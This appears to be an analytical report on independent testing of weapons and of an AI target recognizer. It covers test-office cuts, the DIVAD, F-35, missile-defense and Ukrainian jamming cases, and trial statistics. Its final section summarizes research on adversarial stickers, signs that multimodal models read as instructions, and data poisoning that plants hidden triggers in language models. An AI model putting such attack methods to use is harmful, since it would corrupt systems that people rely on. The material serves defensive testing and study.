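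The auditors made no formal recommendations but asked Congress to consider, among other things, whether the law should require oversight of middle-tier programs and whether the Pentagon needs its own test database. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 already requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job. Congress had also told the office to explain the effect of the cuts within 60 days of a spending law, but the office had not done so by May 2026.

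DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* presents the change more favorably, as a focus on the duties the law requires and closer work with partners to speed up delivery. It would be reasonable to drop oversight of a program whose testing is over. It is harder to accept that the office can perform its legal duties as well with a third of the posts and little knowledge of jamming.

Staff had warned GAO of undocumented shortfalls, but the auditors did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with one. This is weak evidence in either direction, because the cuts were about a year old when the audit ended and undocumented faults are hard for auditors to find.

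### The withdrawal of the public reports

Outsiders lost their easiest way to check when the Pentagon took down the annual reports in July 2026, citing the danger of adversaries mining them with AI. The Pentagon says authorized defense partners can still read them on a secure site, but they need an access card that requires an FBI background check. Officials took the reports down once before, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but journalists could still get printed copies, according to The Straits Times. Earlier in 2026, defense officials had also blocked publication of GAO's yearly F-35 report for the first time in more than 20 years.

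The removal was a weak security measure. POGO reported that the files were still on the same website on August 17, and that anyone who knew or could find the addresses could open them. Adversaries also had up to 25 years to copy the old reports. The security argument is stronger for future reports, which will describe weapons that nobody has fixed yet. But Congress has already weighed that argument, because the law requires an annual version without classified or controlled material. Warren and Norcross asked for the analysis behind the decision and a reply by August 26. They sent Hegseth 26 questions, including which companies or services had helped choose the programs dropped from the oversight list.

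### What independence requires for a learned model

Formal independence does little good if the vendor decides what the tester may see. This matters more for the vehicle recognizer than for a howitzer, which a tester can drive, fire and crawl underneath. The recognizer's tester can fly the drone, but the vendor owns everything else the tester needs.

The tester would know from the training data which conditions to test most. Suppose the army can log only 2,000 vehicles in field trials. If the tester finds that only 40 of the 50,000 training images show snow, a large part of those trials should take place in snow. Without the data, the tester would have to spread the trials thinly across many conditions or guess which ones to focus on.

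The model file matters because someone could change it without anybody noticing. The Marine Corps planned to run operational tests on the first G/ATOR radars with one kind of semiconductor, although about 80% of the radars it meant to buy would use a newer kind. Program officials thought the change was minor, but the test office insisted on testing the newer kind. A tester can see a new semiconductor in the parts list, but to confirm that the drones in the field carry the version of the model that passed, the tester needs the file itself and a short code calculated from it that changes if any parameter does.

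The vendor's log of its trials helps the tester spot a lucky result. The vendor's training records would also show how many versions the developers trained and which failures they already knew about.

Independent testers don't get this access automatically. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at four federal agencies, including the Pentagon. Some agencies buy AI as a service, where the vendor keeps supplying the model's output, so there may be no model file to give a tester. The agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their purchases, such as which contract terms on data rights or testing had worked, but all four agreed to start. The Pentagon is also exempt from the requirement to publish an inventory of its AI uses, which makes it harder for outsiders to know what needs testing.

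The army should settle access before it signs the first contract, while three vendors are competing. Once its units depend on one vendor's recognizer, it would be asking for the same rights from the only seller. The contract could give the testers:

- the frozen model file for every version delivered, and the right to run it on government computers
- the training data, or a supervised place to inspect it
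- the log of training runs, trials and known failures
- notice of any change to the model before it reaches a drone
- freedom to report the results, including bad ones, to the test office and Congress

Vendors have fair reasons not to share their data. It may be their most valuable asset, or they may have licensed it from someone who forbids sharing. A leak would also help an enemy find the model's weak points. Supervised inspection would address much of this, but it needs secure rooms, and the test office now has fewer of them. Legal rights to the data don't guarantee practical access either. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* reports that the Air Force officials who had trouble getting data on the T-7A jet also had difficulty moving large files because of cybersecurity rules. A set of 50,000 images at five megabytes each would also be large, at 250 gigabytes.

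The tester also needs people who can use the material it receives. A reviewer who covers four programs and has never trained a model will learn little from a vendor's logs. The 2025 reorganization closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, though some of its staff or duties may have moved elsewhere. The Pentagon's manual for testing AI can help with method, but reviewers also need experience training models. If the army can't hire people with that experience, it could borrow them from a government laboratory that did not help build the recognizer.

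Finally, the tester should not depend on the model under test. Suppose the recognizer mislabels 30 of 1,000 civilian vehicles as armored, a rate of 3% against the army's limit of 1%. The testers label the test images with a commercial tool that runs on the same vendor's model and repeats 25 of the 30 mistakes. Only the other 5 are counted as errors, so the measured rate is 0.5% and the recognizer passes. Rechecking only the images where the tool and the recognizer disagree would miss the 25 shared mistakes.

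The test office would also have a commercial conflict of interest if it used a vendor's model to draft its evaluations, because finding that model unreliable would cast doubt on the office's own earlier work. Such reliance on AI is plausible for an office that has lost most of its staff, and Warren and Norcross have asked how it will measure its performance where AI takes over some duties. Complete separation between the testers' AI tools and the models they test may be impractical, since rival models can share training data and few companies make the best ones. The testers could still label the deciding cases by hand from the log of vehicles driven past the drone, keep custody of the test images, and state in the report which AI tools they used and who sold them.

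## Choosing realistic conditions and enough trials

An independent tester who has the vendor's model file still has to decide where to fly the drone, over which vehicles and how many times. Those choices tend to make the test less like combat, even when nobody intends it. Drivers are easier to hire in June than in February. Fog cancels flights, so the remaining flights have clear air. Safety officers keep the vehicles slow and well apart, and the operator has read the schedule and knows that five tanks will come over the hill at ten o'clock.

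Each of these decisions is reasonable, but together they can determine whether the system passes. If the army's recognizer finds 94% of armored vehicles on clear days but 60% in snow, it meets the army's 90% requirement overall as long as snow covers no more than about 12% of the test vehicles. A tester who schedules tests by the weather forecast could pass it in good faith.

### How the Sergeant York's targets flew

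The US Army's DIVAD gun, formally named Sergeant York, carried two 40-millimeter cannons on a tank chassis, with a radar to find aircraft and a computer to aim. The Army planned to buy 614 of them to replace the older Vulcan gun.

An aircraft that turns while the shells are in the air is very hard for such a gun to hit, because radar shows where the aircraft is but not where it will go next. Washington Monthly's *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (1984) reports that when two prototypes competed in 1980, the target drones flew only in straight lines. The general in charge of the program told the magazine's reporter that of course the gun would miss a maneuvering target. One of his aides said the Army had determined that Soviet aircraft would not take evasive action. The reporter had criticized the gun in print since 1982, but the general had no reason to invent a weakness in his own program.

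A five-day test at Fort Bliss, Texas, in July 1984 added to the suspicion. According to Washington Monthly, the gun could not find a helicopter drone fitted with one radar reflector, a device that strengthens the echo, so testers ended up using four. Army officers said the reflectors made the small drone look like a larger Soviet helicopter. An unnamed Pentagon radar expert said they strengthened the echo many times more than was needed for that.

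The magazine also says that the test included no jamming and no other aircraft. But Connor (1984), a GAO official, told a Senate committee that the Army had assessed the gun against jamming and against several aircraft at once. The Army's testers reported that the gun hit moving targets but was unreliable, performed poorly against distant targets under jamming, and had trouble keeping up with tanks. GAO later judged the test inconclusive because the conditions were unrealistic and the trials too few. That seems fairer than the radar expert's verdict of "a total fraud".

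In June 1985 the Army tested the DIVAD gun in New Mexico by firing at remote-controlled F-100 fighters and Huey helicopters. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Office Questions Value of DIVAD Gun Tests* (1985) reports that John Krings, the director of the new Pentagon test office, wrote to Congressman Denny Smith that the targets could not maneuver or hover as Soviet aircraft would. Ford Aerospace, which built the gun, announced that it had destroyed six of seven jets and all three helicopters. Smith replied that an Army videotape showed the targets making far more than 18 passes, with two guns in each test.

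Nine kills in more than 18 passes is less than one kill per two passes. Some passes may not have been attempts, since a drone can fly by just to line up, but "six of seven" is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an attempt.

### Four verdicts on the same battles

The firing trials used real shells but unrealistic flying. In another part of the 1985 testing, crews fought simulated battles with lasers in place of shells, so the attackers could behave more like an enemy. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) describes 51 valid trials of 30 minutes each. The gun would pass if the force it protected lost 27% to 36% fewer vehicles and troops to air attack than a force protected by Vulcan.

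| Evaluator | Evidence it relied on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Army experimentation center | Mainly the 1,200 or more chances to engage an aircraft | Ineffective |
| Army operational test agency | The trials, minus those in which it thought the aircraft posed no threat | Met the criterion, but broke down too often |
| Office of the Secretary of the Army | The trials | Significantly better than Vulcan |
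| Pentagon test office | The same data as the Army | A marginal improvement, ineffective and unsuitable |

Each higher level of the Army judged the gun more favorably, much as the Ajax reports in Britain improved as they moved up. The Pentagon told GAO that the later evaluators had more and better data. However, the Army required the gun to be ready for use 90% of the time, and it was ready no more than 64% of the time. The Army's test agency estimated that counting waits for spare parts and administrative delays would have lowered this to 33%.

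The experimentation center preferred the 1,200 engagement chances because 51 trials seemed too few to be conclusive. But chances within one battle share the same crew, weather and attackers, so they provide much less evidence than 1,200 independent trials would.

The gun did better in tests under controlled conditions, where it met 141 of 163 contract specifications. The Army considered seven of the 22 misses particularly significant. One was the reliability of the system that powers and moves the gun, which ran 36 hours between failures when the contract required 260. Ford Aerospace still said the gun had met its contract, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). The company's warranty covered only the contract specifications, so it gave the Army no protection if the gun met them all and still failed in battle.

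The summaries that reached Congress also left out how much of the planned testing was never done. Connor testified that the Army had planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive 4,000 miles to check durability. It fired about 3,600 rounds and drove less than 300 miles, in part because the gun kept breaking down. The data sheet for Congress noted only that there had been fewer test events than planned.

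Time reported that Congress had released money for more guns only on condition that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger certify that the weapon met its contract specifications. Weinberger instead canceled the weapon on August 27, 1985, after 64 had been delivered, because its improvement over existing weapons was not worth the cost. He also suggested that its cannons lacked the range to reach Soviet helicopters armed with modern missiles. Washington Monthly had argued a year earlier that helicopters would have to come closer to find their targets. But in the simulated battles, helicopters that stayed out of the gun's range inflicted heavy losses, which tests against drones on fixed flight paths could not have shown.

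### Two disputed stories

The best-known story about the gun is that its radar locked on to a latrine fan. Washington Monthly had printed it by November 1984, adding that Ford officials asked the reporter who broke it to write "building fan" or "exhaust fan" instead. The Los Angeles Times' *Shooting Down a Loser*, an editorial published after the cancellation, placed the incident in "one recent test", and a later retelling by Defense Media Network placed it in the final trials. Something like this probably happened, since the company apparently argued only about the type of fan. But the date has changed between accounts, and the story doesn't show how often the gun hit aircraft.

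A critic who had watched tapes of the firing trials made a more serious accusation, that the Army blew up target drones after the gun fired to make it look as if the gun had hit them. According to European Stars and Stripes (1985), Army officials told reporters that they had destroyed the drones because the drones had strayed out of the safety zone. A tape of a drone exploding shortly after a burst of fire is consistent with either account. A timed log of destruct signals and drone positions could have settled the matter, so any range that can destroy its own targets should keep one.

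### The F-35 and the range that was too small

The F-35 fighter's operational test had to include many modern air defenses working together, which open-air ranges could not stage. Testers finished the required flights over a range in Nevada on September 10, 2019, and planned a few more over a sea range off California. The test plan also called for pilots to fly 64 missions in a simulator, the Joint Simulation Environment, against realistic numbers of current enemy systems.

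The simulator is a network of cockpits where pilots fly together through a modeled battlefield, and software simulates the jet's sensors, its weapons and the enemy. The government took over its development from Lockheed Martin in 2015, and by 2020 it was more than three years late, DOT&E reported. Pilots finished the 64 missions on September 21, 2023, according to Breaking Defense (2023). By then the factory had built more than 900 jets. DOT&E later concluded that the simulator had made adequate testing possible because it offered dense threats that testers could not have arranged in the open air.

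A simulator must be tested before its scores can be trusted. Engineers first compare each simulated component, such as a sensor, with flight data from the real one, then compare the whole simulated jet with the real jet. If the match is close enough, officials accredit the simulator, meaning they accept it for a stated purpose. In *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, its report on fiscal 2022, DOT&E warned that problems found at this stage could delay the trials again.

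A simulator can be accurate enough for practice without being accurate enough to judge the aircraft. When the program moved the simulator under the office that runs its training simulators, DOT&E was concerned about whether it would stay accurate enough for scored trials. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), which helped with the comparison, says simulated data are less noisy than flight data. If pilots see less noisy data in the simulator than they would in the air, they may make better decisions there than they could in the real jet.

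A more basic weakness of the comparison is that live data come from the same ranges that can't stage a dense defense, so engineers can check the simulator only in simpler cases. For harder ones, evaluators must assume that the model of each enemy radar is right and that nothing unexpected happens when many radars operate at once. Testers can reduce the risk by recording the simulator's prediction for the hardest mission a range can stage before flying it. If the results agree with the prediction, that is better evidence than agreement reached by adjusting the model afterwards.

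A few live flights are also a weak check on a simulator. Suppose a simulator predicts that the drone's recognizer will find 90% of armored vehicles, and in a live trial it finds 7 out of 10. If the prediction were right, the recognizer would still find 7 or fewer about 7% of the time, so many analysts would not reject the simulator. Yet the recognizer's true rate could easily be 70%.

DOT&E is exploring whether generative AI, combined with live recordings, can supply more varied test data. For the vehicle recognizer, that might mean adding artificial snow to summer images. This is cheap, but the recognizer may react to small differences between artificial and real snow that people do not notice. The army could photograph 200 vehicles in real snow, generate matching artificial scenes, and compare the recognizer's labels case by case. If the recognizer does much better on the artificial scenes,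 those scenes can't replace a winter trial.

### What a score from a limited test can prove

Suppose the recognizer finds 93 of 100 armored vehicles in a field trial. The army wants to know its true rate, the share it would find over a very long run of similar vehicles. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for that rate. If testers repeated the trial many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

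The simplest version starts from the standard error, which measures how much the score would vary by luck:

√(0.93 × 0.07 / 100) = 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points

Testers multiply this by 1.96 and get about 5 points on either side, for an interval of 88% to 98%. This shortcut works badly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. The exact binomial method instead excludes true rates that would make the observed result too unlikely. If the true rate were 86%, the recognizer would find 93 or more vehicles only about 2.5% of the time, so 86% is roughly the lower end. The same reasoning gives an upper end of 97%.

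The recognizer has therefore scored above the army's 90% requirement, but this result doesn't prove that it meets the requirement. If it found 930 of 1,000, the interval would be about 91% to 95%, entirely above the requirement. Ford's figure was weak evidence. Even if six of seven was the right count, the exact method gives an interval from 42% to almost 100%, and that interval applies only to jets that flew straight.

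The army's other requirement allows the recognizer to mislabel no more than 1% of civilian vehicles. Suppose that a trial produces no errors at all. If the true error rate were exactly 1%, the chance of getting one vehicle right would be 0.99, and the chance of getting *n* in a row right would be 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The army wants that chance to be below 5%:

- After 298 vehicles it is 5.004%, which is just too high.
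- After 299 vehicles it is 4.95%.

The army needs 299 error-free encounters to show with 95% confidence that the mislabeling rate is at most 1%. Testers often approximate this calculation with the rule of three. After *n* trials without an error, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 trials.

A recognizer that mislabels 0.5% of civilian vehicles, half the limit, would get through 299 without an error only 22% of the time. The army could allow one error if it tested 473 vehicles, or two if it tested 628. It has to choose the rule before the trial. If testers start with 299 vehicles and extend to 473 only when they see one error, the chance of passing a recognizer whose true error rate is 1% rises from about 5% to nearly 8%.

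The calculation also assumes 299 separate encounters. If the army films 30 buses and trucks ten times each, it has 300 images, but the recognizer may label the same bus the same way every time. In the worst case the army effectively has only 30 trials, and a test with no errors shows only that the error rate is below about 10%. In a test this strict, images recorded as the wrong vehicle can also make a good recognizer fail, so the army needs the log of vehicles that the testers drove past.

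### Twenty-four kinds of road

The 299 encounters support a claim only about the conditions in which they took place. The army might care about two kinds of light (day and dusk), four seasons and three kinds of terrain (open country, forest and town). That makes 24 combinations, and establishing the 1% limit separately in each takes 7,176 error-free encounters (24 × 299). If the army can log only 2,000 encounters in its field trials, it can establish the limit in at most six combinations.

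If the army spreads 299 vehicles over all 24 combinations, about 12 in each, and the recognizer makes no errors, the army has shown that the average error rate over that mix is at most 1%. For any single combination, 12 clean trials rule out only error rates above 22%. A recognizer that mislabels 5% of civilian vehicles in snowy towns at dusk would get through its 12 trials there without an error more than half the time. A unit that spends the winter in such a town would meet those conditions more often than the test did, so the 1% limit may not hold for it.

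Pooling combinations is justified if the error rate is about the same in each. The army could reasonably merge spring and autumn if the trees and the light look alike, which reduces the 24 combinations to 18 and the total number of trials to 5,382. Merging summer with winter would be reckless, because snow changes the invented recognizer's error rate. Merging day with dusk is harder to judge, because a camera that works well at dusk on an open road may fail under trees.

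For an ordinary gun, an engineer can often use physics to justify pooling results from different conditions, for example by calculating how much cold air slows a shell. Nobody can do this for a learned model by reading its parameters. The army would have to measure whether the pooled conditions give similar results, and a small trial may miss a difference that matters.

Designed experiments help testers learn more from the trials they can run, and DOT&E still recommends them in its March 2026 report. Suppose the army can log 960 armored vehicles. One plan starts with a summer day in open country and changes one condition at a time, which takes seven set-ups of about 137 vehicles. A designed experiment puts 40 vehicles in each of the 24 combinations of light, season and terrain. Every vehicle then helps measure the effects of all three conditions. For light, for example, testers can compare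 480 vehicles by day with 480 at dusk, across the same seasons and terrains.

If the recognizer finds about 90% of the vehicles, the standard error of the difference in detection rate between day and dusk is about 1.9 percentage points under the designed plan and 3.6 under the other. The designed plan also includes snow at dusk in a forest, which the other omits, so testers can find out whether two mild difficulties combine into a serious one. They can save more trials by leaving out some combinations, but then they must assume that the missing ones have no such effect.

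A design like this is good at finding where a recognizer is weak, but it does not prove a 1% limit in every combination, because 40 encounters without an error show only that the error rate is below about 7%. The army could use it early to find the worst three or four combinations, and then test those with most of its remaining vehicles.

### When a small change breaks a learned model

This only works if someone has listed the conditions that matter. In December 2021, Defense One reported on an experimental US Air Force target recognition program described by Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official. Its developers had trained it on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slanting angle. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time, though its confidence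 scores implied about 90%.

Varying the light, season and terrain would not have revealed that fault. Testing every combination on the army's list from two camera angles would double the combinations to 48 and the error-free encounters needed to 14,352, and somebody would still have to think of testing several vehicles at once. The case also shows that a model's confidence is a poor warning of trouble, since an operator who relied on the scores would have had no reason to doubt the labels.

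Bloomberg reported in 2024 on Project Maven, the Pentagon's main program for finding targets in images with AI. Soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and Maven's rate fell below 30% in snow. The reported figures don't include the number of tanks shown, so their confidence intervals are unknown. If the snow result came from 20 tanks, the true rate could be above 50%. Still, a fall of about half in ordinary winter weather is too large to ignore, and it suggests the invented recognizer's drop from 94% to 60% is not exaggerated.

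Both accounts describe past results. Developers may have since retrained these models on snow and overhead views, so neither figure shows how the versions now in use would perform. To be useful, a newer score would also need to come with the model version, the sensor, the number of separate vehicles and the test conditions.

The army can't list every condition in advance, but it can test whether its list is good enough. It could hold back 200 of its 2,000 vehicles and let soldiers from the first unit due to receive the drone choose the road, the vehicles and the day, without telling the developers. If the recognizer does much worse in that test than in the 24 planned combinations, the list is missing something that matters, and the testers can use the few hundred images from the test to find out what.

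## Putting enemy countermeasures into the test

The soldiers who choose the road for that last trial want to see how well the recognizer works in ordinary traffic, but an enemy would try to make it fail. A countermeasure is anything an enemy does to defeat a weapon, such as jamming its signals, camouflaging vehicles or setting out decoys.

Suppose an enemy has 40 real tanks and puts three inflatable ones beside each, and the recognizer can't tell them apart. The army has 40 guided munitions and fires each at a different object labeled "armored," picked at random. On average, 10 munitions, or 25%, are fired at real tanks. If a munition destroys its target 90% of the time, the army destroys an average of 9 tanks, compared with 36 without the decoys.

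The recognizer could meet both of the army's requirements and still waste three-quarters of the munitions, because neither requirement covers decoys. The army also needs to know the share of decoys that the recognizer labels as armored, which it can estimate only by including decoys in the test. If the recognizer correctly labels 90% of the 40 real tanks but also labels half of the 120 decoys as armored, it produces 36 correct labels and 60 wrong ones, so 37.5% of the munitions go to real tanks. If it mislabels only a tenth of the decoys, 75% of the munitions go to real tanks.

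### Why testers leave the enemy out

Some of the reasons are practical. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, part of its fiscal 2025 report, lists range safety, security, cost and logistics as limits on live testing. A jammer strong enough to disturb a bomb's satellite navigation can also disturb airliners nearby. The ranges also lack equipment. DOT&E wants more jammers, and more kinds of them, to imitate those a major power would use against radar, GPS and data links. It also wants mock enemy vehicles with realistic coatings, camouflage and decoys. Recent shipboard electronic warfare programs had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated.

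Testing against enemy countermeasures can expose secrets in two ways. A faithful copy of an enemy's jammer reveals how much American intelligence knows about it, and an open-air test can show a watching enemy which countermeasures worked.

Engineers also have a sound reason to leave countermeasures out at first. If a new missile misses while being jammed, they may not know whether the jamming or a loose fin was the cause. The first large tests of Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, took this approach. They checked the software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). But a program may declare success after proving the basic function and never test against countermeasures.

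The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) calls for representative threats based on the latest intelligence, including threats that use AI, and for a plan to reevaluate each weapon as threats change. It applies to missile defense as well as to ordinary programs. But a range can't test a weapon against a jammer it doesn't have, and the Pentagon test office now has a gap in electronic warfare expertise.

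### Decoys in homeland missile defense

Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the American system for stopping a few long-range missiles, has the longest public record of this problem. A rocket carries a small craft called a kill vehicle into space, where the craft steers itself into the incoming warhead to destroy it. Because space has no air to slow light objects, a balloon released beside a warhead keeps pace with it, and the kill vehicle must tell the two apart.

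The kill vehicle can't pick out the warhead by shape, because every object appears to its infrared sensor as a point of light until a second or two before impact. By then it may be too late to switch targets. Wright (2019), in *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018*, calculates from a published design for an advanced kill vehicle that one second of hard maneuvering would shift its path by only about 20 meters, while the objects may be hundreds of meters apart. So the kill vehicle measures each object's brightness and how its light fluctuates, and compares the readings with stored predictions. Wright wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long criticized the program, but much of his evidence comes from Pentagon briefings and reports.

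In two early flights in 1997 and 1998, the kill vehicle flew past a group of objects to observe them and couldn't distinguish some of the decoys from the mock warhead. The program did not use those decoys in the intercept tests that followed. The first intercept test, in October 1999, used a balloon about six times as bright as the mock warhead, and the program loaded this information into the kill vehicle beforehand.

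A mishap in July 2000 showed how much depended on the stored predictions. The balloon failed to inflate properly, and the general in charge said on camera, "The decoy is not going to look exactly like what we expected." The kill vehicle then failed to separate from its rocket, so nobody learned whether it could have handled the difference.

The Pentagon planned to make the March 2002 test harder by using three balloons instead of one, according to Boese's report at the time, *Missile Defense Test To Have Three Decoys*. The two new balloons were a half to a third as bright as the warhead, according to Wright, so the kill vehicle had more objects to sort, but none of the balloons resembled the warhead. Two months later the Missile Defense Agency classified the details of future test targets, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight appendix 7* (2016). This kept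 useful information from attackers, but outsiders could no longer easily check how hard the tests were.

The hit record runs through the latest live intercept test, in December 2023. It combines the table in *Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests* (Lewis and Grego, 2021) with one later hit.

| Years | Attempts | Clear hits | Decoys in the tests that hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2002 | 8 | 5 | One to three balloons, each much brighter or dimmer than the warhead |
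| 2004–2010 | 7 | 2 | None; in 2008 they failed to deploy |
| 2013–2023 | 5 | 4 | One or two in 2014 and 2017, possibly one in 2019, undisclosed countermeasures in 2023 |

That makes 11 clear hits in 20 attempts. The Pentagon counts one more, a September 2006 test in which the kill vehicle struck the target a glancing blow. Michael Gilmore, who later directed the Pentagon test office, called it "a hit, but not a kill", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*. The agency's own list shows that an intercept was not an objective of that flight.

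The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2018) also gives a much better total, 86 hits in 105 attempts, but that figure includes shorter-range systems. The homeland system had clearly hit in 9 of 18 attempts by then.

The eight clear failures support the agency's case for building up in steps. Three kill vehicles failed to separate, two interceptors never left the ground, one sensor's cooling failed and two kill vehicles had guidance faults. A more convincing decoy would have taught engineers nothing on any of those flights. Each test since 2008 has cost roughly $210 million to $360 million, so a program can't afford to lose many to avoidable confusion. The agency says flight tests supply data to anchor its computer models, which can then explore cases it can't afford to fly. An attacker might also struggle with decoys, since the Americans' own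 balloons failed twice.

In May 2017 the system hit a target of intercontinental range for the first time. Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat* reports that the agency's director, Vice Admiral Jim Syring, called the test realistic and confirmed that it included decoys. Wright judged from the test video that the one decoy was much dimmer than the warhead. The warhead was also spun to give a steady signal, although a real one might tumble. The agency had planned tests against a tumbling warhead for 2001 and 2002 but had flown none by the end of 2018.

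Increasing the difficulty in steps made sense for the early flights, but after two decades the tests had not become much harder. The agency rated the difficulty of picking out the warhead in 2014 near the minimum on its own scale. The War Zone's *This Is Exactly How The Latest Ballistic Missile Defense Test Worked* reports that the 2023 target did use countermeasures. That test may have been harder, but the nature of the countermeasures is secret. The four hits since 2014 are also encouraging, though a system that hit only 40% of the time would still hit four times in a row about 2.5% of the time.

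*Golden Dome* (Lamb and Grego, 2025) argues that nobody has shown that any American system can intercept even one warhead in the conditions of a nuclear attack. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, also from the fiscal 2025 report, credits the homeland system with a demonstrated ability to stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures. The two statements are compatible, and DOT&E's is more useful because it specifies the kind of attack the evidence covers.

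DOT&E also reports that the agency often designs flight tests to show a specific new capability rather than to be realistic, and that enemies develop threats faster than the agency can build targets and models to match. The models were supposed to cover conditions that flight tests couldn't, but in fiscal 2024 the agency stopped funding a simulation of the whole system, which DOT&E says is necessary to assess the system fully. The agency's only homeland engagement in fiscal 2025 was simulated, using live radar data on a real target.

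### Guided shells and bombs in Ukraine

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself using GPS and an onboard motion sensor. Its designers did consider jamming. In early 2014 the Army fired a new version, Increment 1b, in an operational test in Arizona. The shell met its 10-meter accuracy requirement whether or not jammers were on, according to DOT&E's *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*. The median miss across all shells was 2 meters. The Army approved full production that June.

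In Ukraine, more than half of Excalibur shells hit their targets in early 2023. Within months the share fell below 10%, according to confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post. The New York Times reported a drop from 55% in January to 6% in August, based on reports covering nearly 3,000 shells, according to Kyiv Post. Both accounts rely on Ukrainian military assessments, quite possibly the same ones, so they only weakly confirm each other.

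The assessments warned that crews fired far fewer shells later in the period and that observers did not see many of them land. Small numbers would not explain the fall in accuracy. If observers had seen only 50 shells land in August and three had hit, the 95% interval would run from about 1% to 17%, still far below 55%. It would matter more if the shells that observers saw differed from those they missed. Jamming may also not be the whole cause, because other Western guided shells became less accurate too, including some that don't use GPS, and nobody has explained why.

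The Post does not say which version of Excalibur Ukraine fired, so the Arizona test and the Ukrainian results may concern different shells. Even if the shells were the same, both results could be correct, because the jamming may have differed. DOT&E's public summary mentions jamming but does not give its strength or the number of jammers. A claim that the shell works under jamming therefore applies only to the unspecified equipment used on the range that winter.

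Bombs fitted with a GPS guidance kit called JDAM followed a similar, better-documented course. Ukraine began using them in February 2023, and they surprised the Russians. Within weeks the hit rate dropped, and bombs missed by between 65 feet and about three-quarters of a mile. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* describes leaked American documents that raised the same concern. The United States and the manufacturers delivered a more resistant version in May. Russian forces added jammers over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July, although it was above 60% for much of the year.

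Ukraine and its suppliers tried several other remedies:

- Washington stopped sending Excalibur shells.
- Ukrainian drones attacked known jammers before crews fired guided rockets.
- Ukraine asked for unguided cluster rockets, which have no satellite signal to lose and can still hit something when they land off center.
- The British Storm Shadow missile proved less susceptible because it also has two other ways of navigating, one of which matches the terrain below to a stored map.

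Nearly 90% of American GBU-39 small glide bombs hit their targets. A ground-launched version did badly, so a munition's good results with one launch method may not carry over to another. Ukrainian officials expected even the weapons that still worked to become less effective within a year.

A senior American defense official told the Post that the Pentagon had expected Russian jamming to defeat some guided munitions. If so, it should have told users how soon that would happen and had the next fix ready. Testers can also learn things from combat that they couldn't reproduce in a test, but only if someone shares the data. DOT&E says it has no access to the Army data it needs to assess Patriot's performance.

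### Aiming at the model itself

A jammer attacks the signal that a weapon depends on. If the weapon uses a learned model, the enemy can also attack what the model learned, by changing the scene in front of the camera, tampering with the training data, or acting in a way that the developers never showed the model.

The first is evasion, in which the enemy changes how an object looks so that the model mislabels it, though a person might not be fooled. A recognizer that can learn to treat mud as a sign of tanks can also give a patch of odd color more weight than the turret and tracks.

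Eykholt and colleagues tested this on real objects in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018). They put black and white stickers on a stop sign, which people could still read, and ran images and video of it through a sign-recognition model. The model gave the wrong label they chose in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car.

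Commercial products were harder and less predictable targets. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on the sign recognition in commercial vehicles. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research suggested. One likely reason is that many of these systems remember a sign once they detect it, so an attacker has to fool them continuously on the approach.

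The same would apply to a drone. Suppose a painted pattern fools the recognizer in 85% of images, and the drone takes 20 images of each vehicle and reports any vehicle it labels armored at least once. If the images were independent, the pattern would work on all 20 only about 4% of the time. The true figure would be higher, because images of one vehicle from one flight are far from independent. The rule would also increase false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 1% per image, up to 18% of civilian vehicles would be labeled armored at least once. Testers should therefore measure attacks on the complete drone, since the success rate per image can overstate or understate an attack's effect.

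Models that read text as well as images can also mistake the words on a sign for instructions. *CHAI* (Burbano and colleagues, 2025) describes misleading signs that had this effect in simulated driving and drone tasks and on a real robotic vehicle. If a vendor replaces the recognizer with such a model, the army will have to test it against signs and slogans as well as paint.

In poisoning, the second kind of attack, an enemy slips altered examples into the training data. The aim may be to plant a hidden trigger, so that the model behaves normally until it meets, say, a certain mark on a vehicle. This may take only a few altered examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that about 250 planted documents were enough to install a trigger in language models of several sizes, although the largest had more than 20 times as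 much clean training data as the smallest. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and an image recognizer may behave differently. Still, the result undermines the assumption that a large training set dilutes a few bad examples.

An ordinary accuracy test can't be expected to find a trigger. If no vehicle in the field trial carries the mark, the system can give 2,000 correct labels and still respond to the mark later. The tester has to know where the training images came from and who could have changed them, which is another reason for the army to secure access to the data in its first contract.

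The third kind of attack needs no knowledge of machine learning. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre recounts a story about a robot sentry from an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent six days training the robot's detection software while a squad of US Marines walked around it. On the seventh day they put the robot in a traffic circle and challenged the Marines to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, and another stripped branches from a fir tree and walked along disguised as a tree. The robot detected none of the eight Marines.

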